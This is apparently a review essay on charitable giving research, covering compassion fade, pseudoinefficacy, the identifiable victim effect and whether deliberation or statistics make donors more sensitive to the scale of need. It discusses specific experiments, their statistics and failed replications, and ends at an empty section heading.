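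In an experiment Cameron and Payne published in 2011, 120 people read about either one or eight children in Darfur. People who knew the researchers would later ask how much they would donate felt more compassion for one child than for eight. The others felt more for the eight, which suggests that people can feel for a group when they don't expect to be asked for money.

In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,177 people and did not find this pattern. Compassion was higher for eight children than for one, whether or not people had read that they would be asked about donating (p = 0.91 for the difference between the two conditions). Slovic and Västfjäll co-wrote the paper and so were testing a rival to their own theory, but the team used the original materials and a sample nearly ten times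 as large.

The new experiment was still a weak test of suppression because the two groups had similar expectations. Of those who had read about a donation, 67 per cent expected a request, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. When Hagman and colleagues regrouped participants by what they expected, those who expected a request felt more compassion, not less. However, compassionate people may already be more likely to think about donating.

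The result is also hard to reconcile with Slovic's account, which predicts that compassion would be strongest for the single child. And because compassion didn't decrease with the number of children in this experiment, the experiment can't show why it decreases elsewhere.

Västfjäll and colleagues have separate evidence against the idea that people suppress emotion to avoid distress. People who do this should be reacting to unpleasant feelings, but in the experiments pleasant feelings predicted donations and unpleasant ones did not. Students also reported more negative feelings about helping the family of eight than about helping the eight strangers (3.2 versus 2.4 out of 5), yet they offered the family more.

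But pleasant feelings are not necessarily compassion. Västfjäll and colleagues acknowledge that activity in the smile muscle may reflect the pleasure people expect from helping. Donors may expect less pleasure when a gift seems to achieve less. In the first experiment with Rokia and Moussa, students thought their money was less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one (4.1 versus 4.4 out of 5), but this belief did not statistically explain the drop in donations.

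## Showing what one contribution achieves

Someone can understand that a famine threatens three million people, feel for them, and still give nothing because $50 seems pointless against a problem that large. If a sense of futility holds people back, an appeal should show them what their contribution will do. Doing so probably raises donations, but it may not make people much more sensitive to scale, because it draws attention away from the size of the problem.

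### Why a larger need can lower giving

The best argument for this view is that people often help less when the number in need rises, even if the number they can help stays the same. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes two earlier experiments that found this. In one, people thought better of a programme that saved two lives a year when four people were at risk than when 1,700 were. In the other, donors gave far less to a starving seven-year-old if they knew the child was one of millions. Donors who couldn't grasp the millions, or felt nothing about them, would have given the same amount either way.

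Perceived usefulness, rather than sympathy, seems to explain the pattern. In *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) had people compare appeals that differed in the size of the group in need. People were more motivated to help when the group was smaller. Their ratings of the help's usefulness explained this, but their ratings of sympathy and distress did not. *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* reports that sympathy fully explains people's preference for identified victims, so the two effects may need different remedies.

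A sense of futility could make even a donor who cares about every life equally insensitive to the number of people in need. Suppose the donor's concern grows in proportion to that number, N, but the donor then multiplies it by the share of the problem that a gift would solve. If $50 helps k people, that share is k/N, and the response is N × k/N = k, which is the same for a small famine and a vast one. If concern grows less than proportionally, as N^b with b below 1, the response is k × N^(b−1), which falls as the need grows. With b at 0.5, a hundred times as many victims would cut the gift to a tenth.

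A charity that persuades donors to think about the number of people their gift helps (k), and not the share, can stop donations from falling as N rises. But it gives donors no reason to increase their donations, because k stays the same, so elasticity would rise from below 0 only to 0. That is arguably the right response for a donor whose $50 helps the same few people in either famine.

Making the number of people in need vivid could discourage donors. Västfjäll and colleagues mention a charity that printed "3 million in need" above a photograph of a starving child. They think this probably discouraged many donors. If they are right, a comparison that helped readers imagine three million people might discourage them further.

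### Clean water and bottled water

In *The donor is in the details*, Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013) tested whether a concrete example of a charity's work raises donations. They paid 119 passers-by in an American city $2 each and invited them to give some of it to Oxfam, an international aid charity. People who read that Oxfam provides a broad range of aid around the world gave $0.48 on average, while those who read that it helps villagers in West Africa get clean water gave $0.88. In a second experiment with 94 passers-by, those who read about Oxfam in general terms gave $0.40 on average, and those who read about Nothing But Nets, which provides mosquito nets, gave $0.74. The second experiment isolates the effect of a concrete example less well, because the charities differ and the appeal for nets also said that one net can protect at least one child.

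The third experiment asked 197 people online for hypothetical donations. The two versions with an example of Oxfam's work differed by a single word.

| What people read about Oxfam | Mean offer | Easy to picture | Perceived impact | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | $7.54 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Also provides "clean water" | $10.25 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Also provides "bottled water" | $6.95 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

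The clean water and bottled water examples both made it easier to picture how Oxfam would use the money, but only the clean water example raised perceived impact and donations. Sympathy did not differ significantly between the versions. These results are good evidence that vividness alone isn't enough, although some people may have thought bottled water was wasteful, and their disapproval could have cancelled out any benefit of vividness.

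Participants rated the impact after deciding what to give, so they may have been justifying their decision. Cryder and colleagues checked this in the second experiment by running their statistical model in both directions. Perceived impact accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect of detail on donations, and donations accounted for about 16 per cent of the effect of detail on perceived impact, but the two paths did not differ significantly in strength. The main result in each of the three experiments was also close to the usual threshold for significance, with p-values between roughly 0.03 and 0.05. One large preregistered replication would be more convincing than these three results.

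In the first experiment, both versions promised only that the money would go to one of Oxfam's greatest needs, so nobody was buying clean water. Cryder and colleagues suspect that donors intuitively treat one good example as a sign of what the whole charity achieves, and that careful thought would weaken the effect. An example is a poor substitute for information about a charity's effectiveness. None of the three experiments varied the number of people in need, so they show a change in the level of donations but can't show whether donations rise more steeply with that number.

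### Children out of reach

Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether people feel worse about helping one child when they learn of others they can't help. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and asked for donations to a hungry child. Students who read about one child offered 26.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two children, only one of whom would receive the money, offered 20.2. The elasticity of donations with respect to the number of children in need, with the number helped held at one, was therefore −0.39. The second group may have offered less partly because they didn't know which child they would be helping.

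A second study, with 104 students, removed that uncertainty for some of them by telling them the help would go to a girl called Nayani. Students rated the warm glow they expected from donating at 3.3 out of 7 when they saw Nayani alone and 2.5 when they also saw six children they could not help. Their compassion for Nayani also fell, from 4.1 to 3.2.

In a study of 543 Americans, the average warm glow people expected from helping one child was 54.9 out of 100 when that child appeared alone, 50.8 when the child appeared beside one who could not be helped, and 47.1 beside six who could not be helped. The gap between 54.9 and 47.1 is a little less than twice its standard error because answers varied so much. Stronger evidence comes from the same people's ratings of the other versions, which fell by a similar amount. People expected about the same warm glow from helping two children (55.8) as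 from helping one (54.9).

Comparing cases doesn't seem to fix the problem. In a further study, 48 students rated several cases in turn, and they still expected more warm glow from helping one child alone than from helping the same child when there was a second child they could not help. They even expected more from helping the lone child than from helping six children out of seven, although it is hard to call helping six of seven a drop in the bucket.

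The last two studies suggest that pseudoinefficacy depends more on mood than on any judgment that helping is futile. Replacing the six unreachable children with neutral shapes left the warm glow intact. Replacing them with unrelated unpleasant pictures, such as a shark, reduced it about as much as the children had, although the pictures had no bearing on whether a donation would work. Pseudoinefficacy may therefore be misnamed, at least in these experiments, and showing people their impact might not remove it. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest reminding donors that the bad feeling comes from the children they can't help, but they did not test this.

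Only the first study measured donations, and none included more than six children who could not be helped. Predicting a lower warm glow is not always an error, since a person who has just read about six children likely to die may be right to expect to feel sad. It becomes an error if the sadness stops them from helping the seventh child, who can be helped.

### Impact and empathy across many studies

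*Helping one or helping many?* (Butts et al., 2019) combined 41 studies of compassion fade with 13,259 participants. On average, people helped less, and said they would help less, when there were more victims. With so many participants, even a small average drop would be statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that compassion fade is large.

With larger groups of victims, people also thought their help would have less impact and expected to feel less good about helping, but their empathic concern, or feeling for the victims, did not change significantly. This favors the futility view over the idea that sympathy runs out. Further analysis suggested that perceived impact and expected good feeling come first and influence empathy, so people may feel less empathy because they think they can't help as much. But studies that measure all of these at about the same time can't establish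 which comes first.

According to *Epidemiology of compassion*, a later review, Butts and colleagues found that willingness to help fell more steeply with group size when the threat was more severe and the harm more certain. If so, compassion fades most where scale matters most. People may think they can do less about a severe threat, which would fit the futility view. But helping should also seem futile when suffering is likely to continue or recur, and that made no significant difference to how steeply willingness fell. The studies also differed in many ways besides severity.

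More recent evidence makes the average effect less certain. Hagman and colleagues found that people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and in Meier's data, larger groups on GoFundMe raised at least as much as smaller ones. A theory of why help declines explains little in these cases.

### Making people feel able to help

If futility causes compassion fade, making people more confident that they can help should increase compassion for groups more than for individuals. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno tested this with the story of children caught up in the war in Darfur. In their first experiment, described in Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion*, 82 people saw a photograph of either one child or eight. People who had suffered little adversity felt no more compassion for eight children than for one, while those who had suffered more adversity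 felt more compassion for the eight. In a second experiment, people who had suffered more adversity were also more confident that they could help.

Researchers cannot control how much adversity people have suffered, so Lim and DeSteno then tried to change people's confidence that they could help. *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (Quist, 2019) reports that participants took an empathy test and read that empathetic people are more successful at relieving others' pain. The researchers then falsely told half of them that they had scored high. This made people with little past adversity more confident that they could help, and their compassion for the eight children rose to match that of people who had suffered more. However, telling people that they are unusually empathetic may also make them report more compassion for reasons unrelated to confidence, and a charity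 could not honestly copy the method.

Sharma and Morwitz (2016), in *Saving the masses*, distinguish the belief that one can take steps to help from the belief that those steps will work. In four studies, strengthening the first belief raised donations to several beneficiaries, and in two of them it raised those donations more than donations to one beneficiary. This is the best evidence that a sense of impact changes how donations vary with the number of beneficiaries, as well as raising donations overall. But the studies compared only one beneficiary with several, and the effect may only remove a tendency to give less to several than to one. They did not test whether it would help people distinguish 2,000 victims from 200,000.

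### Dividing a problem into parts

A charity can also make a contribution seem larger by dividing the problem into smaller parts. It could present three million hungry people as a list of villages, each small enough for a modest programme to feed completely. This appeals to donors because they prefer to solve a large share of a problem, which is also why a large total discourages them.

That preference can lead to more support for a programme that saves fewer lives than for one that saves more. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an experiment in which each person judged only one version of an airport-safety measure. People supported the measure more if it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives at risk than if it would save 150 lives. Support fell as the share dropped to 95, 90 and 85 per cent, but even at 85 per cent, or about 128 lives, it was higher than for saving 150.

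Whoever draws the boundaries can therefore strongly influence the answer. The same 128 lives are 85 per cent of a group of 150 and a tiny fraction of a country, so a charity working in small, separate communities could attract more donations than one that saves more people in a large city. Dividing every problem into parts of equal size would reduce this advantage. But a donor who sees only one village would still give the same amount whether the famine had reached ten villages or a thousand. For total donations to rise in proportion, somebody who knew the famine's full extent would have to recruit a hundred times as many donors for the larger one.

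Progress is similarly harder to show when the goal is large. A campaign that has funded 90 of 100 villages can show donors that the rest is within reach, while a campaign for 10,000 villages looks barely started after funding the same 90. Finishing one part may also leave people feeling that they have done enough. In the experiments on treating a parasitic disease in Congolese villages, people who first rated a smaller project elsewhere gave the next project no more support, and sometimes less. Because those participants only rated projects, a better test would follow real donors from one finished part to the next.

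### When one person's effect is tiny and uncertain

Showing what a contribution achieves is harder when it helps prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can point to the person it saved. Cryder and colleagues note that prevention has no existing victims to sympathise with and no visible result, since success means that nothing happens. A donor can picture a new well much more easily than an epidemic that never started.

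Suppose a million people campaign for a safety law, and the law lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill eight billion people by one in 10,000. On average, it saves 800,000 lives, or 0.8 per campaigner. If the disaster would kill eight million people instead, the same reduction saves 0.0008 lives per campaigner. Unlike a $50 gift that feeds the same few people in any famine, each campaigner's effort grows in value in proportion to the number of people at risk. Responding equally to both disasters is therefore a mistake, yet campaigners are likely to feel equally insignificant in both cases.

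Telling people the average might help, but a figure such as one in 10,000 is usually a guess, and an advocate can make any campaign look worthwhile by picking a larger one. It is safer to show intermediate results that people can check, such as a completed inspection or a repaired fault. The bottled-water result suggests that such details will persuade only people who already think the step is useful. This is one reason why believing that regulation can work may matter for public support.

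Cryder and colleagues point out that large charities can also raise money with stories about people and projects, and spend part of it on prevention that few donors would have chosen to fund directly. Their staff would then need the sensitivity to scale that donors lack, and the appeal would have to be honest about where the money might go.

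## Teaching, calculation and deliberation

If people ignore scale because they answer by quick intuition, deliberating should restore their sensitivity to it. Deliberation can mean taking more time, doing calculations, hearing a warning about the bias, or discussing the decision with others, but researchers have mostly tested warnings and calculation. In the best-known experiments, both reduced donations to a single child without increasing donations to millions of hungry people, and a later replication makes even the reduction doubtful.

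### Why reasoning might restore scale

Dickert and colleagues argue that people's intuitions about how much help a disaster deserves come from emotions such as sympathy. Nobody can feel a thousand times as much sympathy for a thousand children as for one, but almost anyone can multiply by a thousand, so reasoning may be the only way to reach a proportional response. Reasoning would also help people act on a principle they already hold, since the Vienna participants endorsed proportional aid. Most of them thought that real charities instead add less aid for each additional hungry person than for the one before. With only 40 answers, that pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it suggests that people can see a gap between principle and practice.

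The 2010 earthquake in Haiti affected about 3 million people and drew more than $3 billion in humanitarian aid, while that year's floods in Pakistan affected about 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. That is roughly $1,000 per person affected in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan, and the elasticity of total aid with respect to the number of people affected is about −0.16. A government that had calculated aid per person would almost certainly have noticed the difference. Intuition may not explain all of it, though, because the earthquake killed far more people than the floods did, and Dickert and colleagues concede that aid in Pakistan may have been easier to obtain or more effective.

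### Feeling and calculation

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuation by feeling, in which people go by how they feel about something, from valuation by calculation, in which they apply a rule or do a sum. For example, someone who will work three hours for $30 can calculate that they should work six hours for $60. Valuation by feeling depends on whether there is anything to value, but hardly on how much of it there is. Value therefore jumps between no pandas and one panda, then stays almost flat as the number grows. When people calculate, each further panda adds about as much value as the last.

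In their panda experiment, people who saw photographs offered no more for four pandas than for one, while people who saw only a dot for each panda offered more for four. Both groups had the same numerical information, so an appealing picture can apparently suppress sensitivity to scale. This result fits poorly with the view that numbers influence people only when they evoke a feeling, because people used the number more when the material was less moving. However, Dickert and colleagues mention contrary evidence from Gong and Baron, so emotional material may not always have this effect.

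*Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* suggests that the response is flat because feelings are better at ranking things than at measuring them. A person may feel that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000 without any sense of how much worse. Feelings might then be good enough for identifying the larger of two disasters, but not for deciding how much more to spend on it.

### Teaching people about the bias

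Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested how deliberation affects real donations. In four studies at a university in Pennsylvania, they paid people $5 in one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then let them donate any of it to the charity Save the Children. Some people read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her photograph. Others read statistics about hunger in Africa, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

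Small and colleagues predicted that deliberation would reduce gifts to Rokia but not change gifts made in response to statistics. They reasoned that deliberation can weaken the sympathy Rokia arouses, but that statistics arouse little sympathy and thinking harder about them wouldn't create any.

| Study | What people read or did before donating | Mean gift, statistical victims | Mean gift, Rokia |
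|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 |
| 1 | Lesson about the bias | $1.26 | $1.36 |
| 2 | Lesson saying people react more to specific victims | $1.12 | $1.00 |
| 2 | Lesson saying people react less to statistics | $1.43 | $1.37 |
| 3 | The appeal alone | $1.14 | $2.38 |
| 3 | The appeal for Rokia with the statistics added | – | $1.43 |
| 4 | Questions about feelings | $1.45 | $2.34 |
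| 4 | Sums | $1.54 | $1.19 |

In Study 1, half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. It contrasted the donations for Baby Jessica with the weak response to the thousands of children who would die in car accidents that year. The lesson cut the average gift to Rokia, the specific victim, by more than half and left gifts for the statistical victims almost unchanged. People became more consistent but gave about a third less overall ($1.31 instead of $2.00).

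The evidence that the lesson had no effect on gifts to statistical victims is weaker than the evidence that it reduced gifts to Rokia. Each version had only about 30 people, and their gifts varied widely. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 75 cents in gifts to statistical victims to a rise of about 95 cents, so the study could have missed a considerable increase.

It is also unclear whether the lesson worked by weakening sympathy. People rated how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between versions. The ratings correlated more strongly with gifts among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). Perhaps people who had the lesson felt just as much sympathy for Rokia but relied on it less. But with groups this small, the difference between the correlations could easily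 be due to chance.

The lesson said that people react "more" to specific victims, and some participants may have inferred that the researchers considered this too much. Study 2 tested this by telling half of its 99 participants that people react more strongly to specific victims and the other half that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference. However, Study 2 had no group without a lesson, so only a comparison with Study 1 suggests that the lesson lowered gifts to Rokia.

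Both wordings pointed out an inconsistency, which a donor can remove either by giving less to Rokia or by giving more to everyone else. Small and colleagues note that there is no correct amount to give, so reasoning alone doesn't tell people which gift to change. Giving less to Rokia is also cheaper. Unit asking avoids this problem because donors have already named an amount for one person when they are asked about the group, and the easiest way to be consistent is to give more for the group.

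### Adding statistics or doing sums

Study 3 tested whether people would correct themselves if they saw the statistics and Rokia's story together. The 159 participants read about Rokia, the statistics or both. Adding the statistics to her story lowered the average gift to Rokia from $2.38 to $1.43 (p < 0.05), which was not significantly more than people gave after reading the statistics alone. The statistics may have made people more analytical, but Small and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics may also have made helping one child seem insignificant compared with the total need. Researchers have since tested adding statistics to other appeals, including Lee-Robbins and Adar, who used real donations.

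Study 4 avoided the drop-in-the-bucket problem by using a calculative priming task that Hsee and Rottenstreich had developed. Before they saw the appeal, some of the 165 participants did sums, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. Others wrote down their feelings, for instance on hearing the word "baby". The sums had nothing to do with hunger, so they couldn't have made Rokia's problem look like a small part of a larger one. People who had done sums gave Rokia about half as much as people who had described their feelings, while gifts for the statistical victims barely differed between the two groups.

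Study 4 had no group that did neither task, so it can't show whether the sums lowered gifts to Rokia or the questions about feelings raised them. People who answered the questions gave her $2.34 on average, close to what people gave her without any preparation in Study 3, which suggests that the sums lowered gifts. The paper also reports the same F value, 3.49, for the effect of priming on gifts to Rokia and for its effect on all gifts, but with p-values of less than 0.01 and 0.063. An F of 3.49 fits only the 0.063. The drop in gifts to Rokia is large enough to fit a p-value below 0.01, so the mistake is probably in the F value for those gifts.

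None of the four studies varied the number of victims alone. Rokia also differed from the millions of hungry people in having a name and a face, so the results provide little evidence about how giving changes with the number of victims. The results are compatible with the panda experiment, because calculation could make people respond more to numbers while making them less generous to an appealing individual.

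### A failed replication

Small and colleagues tried to remove the identifiable victim effect, but later evidence suggests that the effect may be very weak. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. If gifts varied as much as they did in Small and colleagues' Study 1, that correlation would mean a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 found in that study. The three experiments best able to detect an effect found almost none, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

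Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, checked whether publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, had inflated even this small average. They reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a technique set out in *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis* (2023). The technique fits many statistical models to the same results, with and without a real effect and with and without publication bias. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that predict the data well. The reanalysis found moderate evidence of publication bias, and the average correlation fell to 0.002. The data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

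Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this technique can pull an estimate toward zero twice. First, the starting assumptions of the models that include an effect can shrink the estimate. Averaging then mixes that estimate with zeros from the models that assume no effect. For example, if the models with an effect estimated a correlation of 0.05 but had only a tenth of the weight, the average would be 0.005. The 0.002 average is therefore a poor guide to the effect's size, if it exists, and an average can hide real effects in particular settings. But the objection doesn't explain why the largest experiments found so little effect.

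Maier and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication of the Pennsylvania research and found no identifiable victim effect. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations (95 per cent interval 0 to 0.3 per cent), compared with about 6 per cent in the original Study 1.

This undermines the finding about deliberation, because a lesson can't remove an advantage that Rokia never had. The original result depends on three groups, one in each of Studies 1, 3 and 4, that gave Rokia an average of $2.34 to $2.83. Every other group in the four studies gave an average of $1.00 to $1.54. Three high averages are less likely to be a fluke than one, so the setting in Pennsylvania may have produced a real effect. But the replication weakens the main reason to fear that teaching people about their biases makes them callous, and it provides no evidence that deliberation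 would raise gifts to statistical victims.

The replication used hypothetical donations, whereas people in the original studies held five one-dollar bills and lost whatever they put in the envelope. An imagined gift costs nothing, so people may offer a lot no matter who needs help, and a difference can be hard to detect when many answers are near the maximum. This seems to have happened to some extent in the replication with 2,003 Americans, which concerned a related experiment. People imagined having $5 and offered about $3 on average, and in one version about 36 per cent offered all $5.

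Still, such effects can appear even when the money is hypothetical. Swedish students favored one child over two by a wider margin with hypothetical money than with real money. A replication with cash would help settle the matter, but an online replication atlas's entry for *Sympathy and callousness* lists only the attempt by Maier and colleagues.

### Telling people to think carefully

The singularity effect is a better test of whether deliberation restores sensitivity to scale, because every victim has a name and a face and only the number of victims changes. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues studied it in *Thinking, good and bad* (2022), with 245 students in Israel and 655 people, mostly students, in Sweden. Participants read about either one or eight three-year-olds with cancer, then said how much of a raffle prize worth about $30 they would donate if they won.

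Some participants decided straight away. Others were first told to consider the decision carefully and rely only on rational considerations. A third group first rated how much four things should influence the decision: the empathy they felt, the number of children, the scope of the problem, and how much they identified with the case. The table combines the last two groups as "after deliberation" because the instruction and the ratings had similar effects on the amounts people offered.

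| Sample and maximum gift | When people decided | One child | Eight children | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 100 shekels | Straight away | 65.0 | 39.2 | −0.24 |
| Israel, 100 shekels | After deliberation | 46.6 | 52.1 | 0.05 |
| Sweden, 250 kronor | Straight away | 130.5 | 121.4 | −0.03 |
| Sweden, 250 kronor | After deliberation | 111.4 | 132.5 | 0.08 |

In Moche and colleagues' studies in Israel and Sweden, average offers to the single child fell after deliberation and average offers to the group of eight rose. Only the fall in Israel was statistically significant (p = 0.01), though the rise there came close (p = 0.08). Averaged over the two appeals, offers fell by about 5 per cent in Israel and 3 per cent in Sweden, and deliberation had no significant overall effect in either country. Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduced help for the single child without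 increasing help for the group, and so made people less willing to help overall. Their averages support the milder conclusion that deliberation may have removed a preference for the single child while reducing the total only slightly. Even after deliberation, eight children received at most 19 per cent more than one.

Rating the four considerations did no better than the simple instruction, perhaps because two of them concerned feelings and so didn't direct attention to the number. In Israel, rating them seemed to do worse on one measure. When eight children needed help, 95 per cent of the students who had read the instruction were willing to give something, compared with 70 per cent of those who had rated the considerations and 73 per cent of those who decided straight away. The Swedish data showed no such difference.

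*Thinking, good and bad*, published by the Swedish research foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, gives a more optimistic account of later work. It presents structured introspection, in which people reflect on their own values, as a validated way to make them give humanitarian concerns more weight, and warns that deliberation alone can worsen biases. But the evidence it cites appears to include the experiments in Israel and Sweden, where reflecting on the four considerations did not significantly raise gifts to the group.

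Deliberation has worked better against other biases. Moche and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced people's preference for attractive victims and for programmes that save a larger share of those at risk. In those experiments, people could see everyone who needed help before they decided. Someone who reads only about eight sick children has nothing to compare them with, however long they think. Deliberation may not be enough even when people can see the options. Dickert and colleagues report that pointing out the trade-off between the share and the number of people saved doesn't seem to change preferences.

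The lesson in Pennsylvania was about identifiable victims, so it didn't test whether people respond more to numbers after learning that they tend to neglect them. Bos tested a more direct warning about this neglect in *The Scope Insensitivity Bias*, a thesis based on a survey of Americans, and compared it with a remedy from earlier research. The results don't show whether the warning works. Bos acknowledges that the measure may have reflected how charitable people were rather than how sensitive they were to scale, and that the data on the other remedy came from a different study at a different time. Bos recommends testing four to ten remedies in a single experiment.

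### Time, arguments and discussion

Experiments have had conflicting results on whether people are more generous when they decide by intuition or after deliberation. Moche and colleagues cite work by Rand and co-workers which suggests that deliberation reduces giving, and a later meta-analysis which found that intuition and deliberation have similar effects. Because those results concern how much people give, they don't show whether extra time to think makes people respond more to the number of victims. The experiments in Israel and Sweden don't show this either, because telling people to think carefully doesn't control how long they spend thinking.

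What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) gave people a philosophical argument based on Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people agree that a passer-by should rescue the child even at some expense, and Singer argues that the same duty extends to children dying far away. The appeal also included the claim that people favor nearby victims because of evolution, not for good reasons. The argument persuaded people to donate, and its effect did not differ significantly from that of an emotional appeal with a picture of one child.

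*Opportunity Cost in Monetary Donation Decisions to Non-identified and Identified Victims* describes two studies that reminded people of other uses for their money. For one-time donations, the reminder reduced people's willingness to help unidentified victims more than their willingness to help identified ones. The Pennsylvania research found the opposite pattern, with deliberation reducing giving only to the identified victim. Reasoning therefore probably has no single effect on giving to statistical victims, since it can include both arguments about duty and thoughts about the household budget.

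Participants in these experiments did not discuss the decision with anyone. Discussion could help, because only one person has to notice the number and mention it, although a group could just as easily focus on a vivid case. Dickert and colleagues suggest ways for governments and aid agencies to build reasoning into their procedures. Officials could have to justify inaction as well as action, or use cost-benefit analysis. An agency could also set a number of lives at risk that automatically triggers a response, so that nobody has to feel the scale of a disaster before acting. But such a threshold is a step function, so if 10,000 lives at risk trigger a response, 10 million will trigger the same one unless the agency also decides in advance how the response should grow.

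## Whether statistics weaken a story

Aid agencies often explain a disaster to the public through the story of one person, and must decide whether to include figures on its scale as well. Some researchers think figures reduce the sympathy a story arouses, while others think a story without figures can't convey how large a problem is. In most experiments, adding figures makes little difference to average donations, and the readers who do respond to them seem to pay little attention to how large the numbers are.

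### What each view predicts

The worry that statistics weaken sympathy comes mainly from Small and colleagues, whose participants gave Rokia 40 per cent less when statistics about hunger accompanied her story. On this view, the story alone should raise the most money, the story with statistics less, and statistics alone the least.

The opposing argument is that the story of one hungry child reads the same whether a famine threatens a thousand people or a million. It may raise plenty of money, but the amount can't depend on the famine's scale. Statistics convey the scale but may leave readers unmoved. A message with both should therefore raise at least as much as the story alone, and more when more people are threatened.

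Both sides could be partly right, because one is mainly concerned with how much people donate and the other with how much donations rise with the number of people at risk. Suppose a story raises $10 per reader regardless of how many people are at risk, and adding that number lowers donations to $6 for a famine threatening a thousand people and $9 for one threatening a million. The charity raises less in both cases, but the elasticity of donations with respect to the number at risk rises from 0 to about 0.06. Most experiments can't detect such a change because they only compare a message that has figures with one that has none.

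### Is one victim more persuasive than many?

The worry about sympathy depends on a single victim's story being more persuasive to begin with. The failed replication of the Pennsylvania research casts doubt on that, as do other large experiments.

The replication with 2,003 Americans repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment on hypothetical donations, in which names and photographs raised offers more for one sick child than for a group of eight. This difference in the effect of names and photographs accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in offers in the original, but about 0.1 per cent in the replication. People felt as much sympathy and distress for eight children as for one, and offered about the same amount. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, but the measure could still detect some influences, since people offered significantly less to children described as Russian than to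 children described as American (d = 0.24).

The participants in the replication read that $500,000 would save either one child or all eight. The larger group was therefore eight times better value, but they offered no more for it. Their equal offers remove the paradox of people giving less to more victims, but still show ordinary scope insensitivity.

Hart, Lane and Chinn point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) that the two appeals in Pennsylvania differed in much more than the number of victims. Rokia's appeal was only about a child, and it included her photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help her. The statistical appeal listed facts in bullet points, with no photograph or explanation of how donations would help, and covered adults as well as children. Any of these differences could have made the statistical appeal less persuasive.

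Hart and colleagues removed most of these differences in a study of 1,085 Americans. Everyone read nearly the same story, about either Rokia or girls across Kenya, with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Participants then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. They offered $7.89 on average, and neither the number of victims (p = 0.96) nor the picture (p = 0.42) made a significant difference. Judging by the spread of answers, the true gap between one girl and many is unlikely to exceed about $1.70 in either direction, which is far smaller, relative to the average gift, than Rokia's advantage in Pennsylvania. However, the appeal for many girls changed only the name and didn't say how many girls there were, so the study is better evidence about one victim versus many than about stories versus statistics.

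Stories may also affect political support differently from donations. Hart and colleagues describe research by Shanto Iyengar in which Americans supported welfare more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing the story of one poor person. In an earlier experiment, Hart found that people supported climate policies more after reading about many polar bears than after reading about one. A story about an individual can lead readers to hold that individual responsible, which may explain the welfare result but hardly explains the polar bear result. Hart and colleagues therefore expected a single victim to raise donations and lower policy support, but they found neither effect.

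### Adding figures about the need

Hart and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments to compare a story, statistics and both together. In it, 924 Americans read an appeal for poor single mothers in either the United States or Kenya. Each appeal featured one named woman, five named women, millions of women with a map of the country, or one woman plus the millions and the map. The four versions did not differ significantly in the feelings they aroused, the donations people offered, or support for volunteering and government help.

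About 230 people saw each version. Donations varied so much that a drop of a tenth could easily have been missed, although a 40 per cent drop like Rokia's would almost certainly have shown up. The participants paid some attention to what they read, since they supported government help much more strongly when the mothers were American. But the country made no significant difference to the amounts they offered, so the donation question may have been a less sensitive measure.

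The best evidence that statistics can weaken an appeal comes from requests to help Syrian refugees. In *Argument-inconsistency in charity appeals*, Erlandsson, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) asked for help for either one identified child or nine unidentified children, with or without a box of statistics about the crisis. The statistics reduced help for the single child but left help for the nine unchanged or slightly higher. This pattern appeared in stated intentions and again in real donations. In a third study, of non-students, fewer people donated after reading a story and statistics together than after reading either alone.

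In that third study, the appeal that mixed a story with statistics did worst. If statistics only reduced sympathy, the appeal with statistics alone should have done worst, since it had no story to arouse sympathy. A sense of futility doesn't explain the results of the first two studies well either, because nine children are almost as small a share of the refugee crisis as one. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that emotional and analytical arguments can each persuade, but that mixing them makes an appeal seem inconsistent. A reader who has just read about one child may wonder why the charity is now talking about the whole crisis.

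That explanation doesn't fit the result for single mothers, where mentioning millions of others alongside one woman's story had no clear negative effect. The amount of statistical detail may matter, since a sentence about millions of other women continues the story, while a box of statistics changes the subject. Researchers could test this by keeping the total number of people fixed and varying how much statistical detail surrounds it.

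### Adding evidence that a charity works

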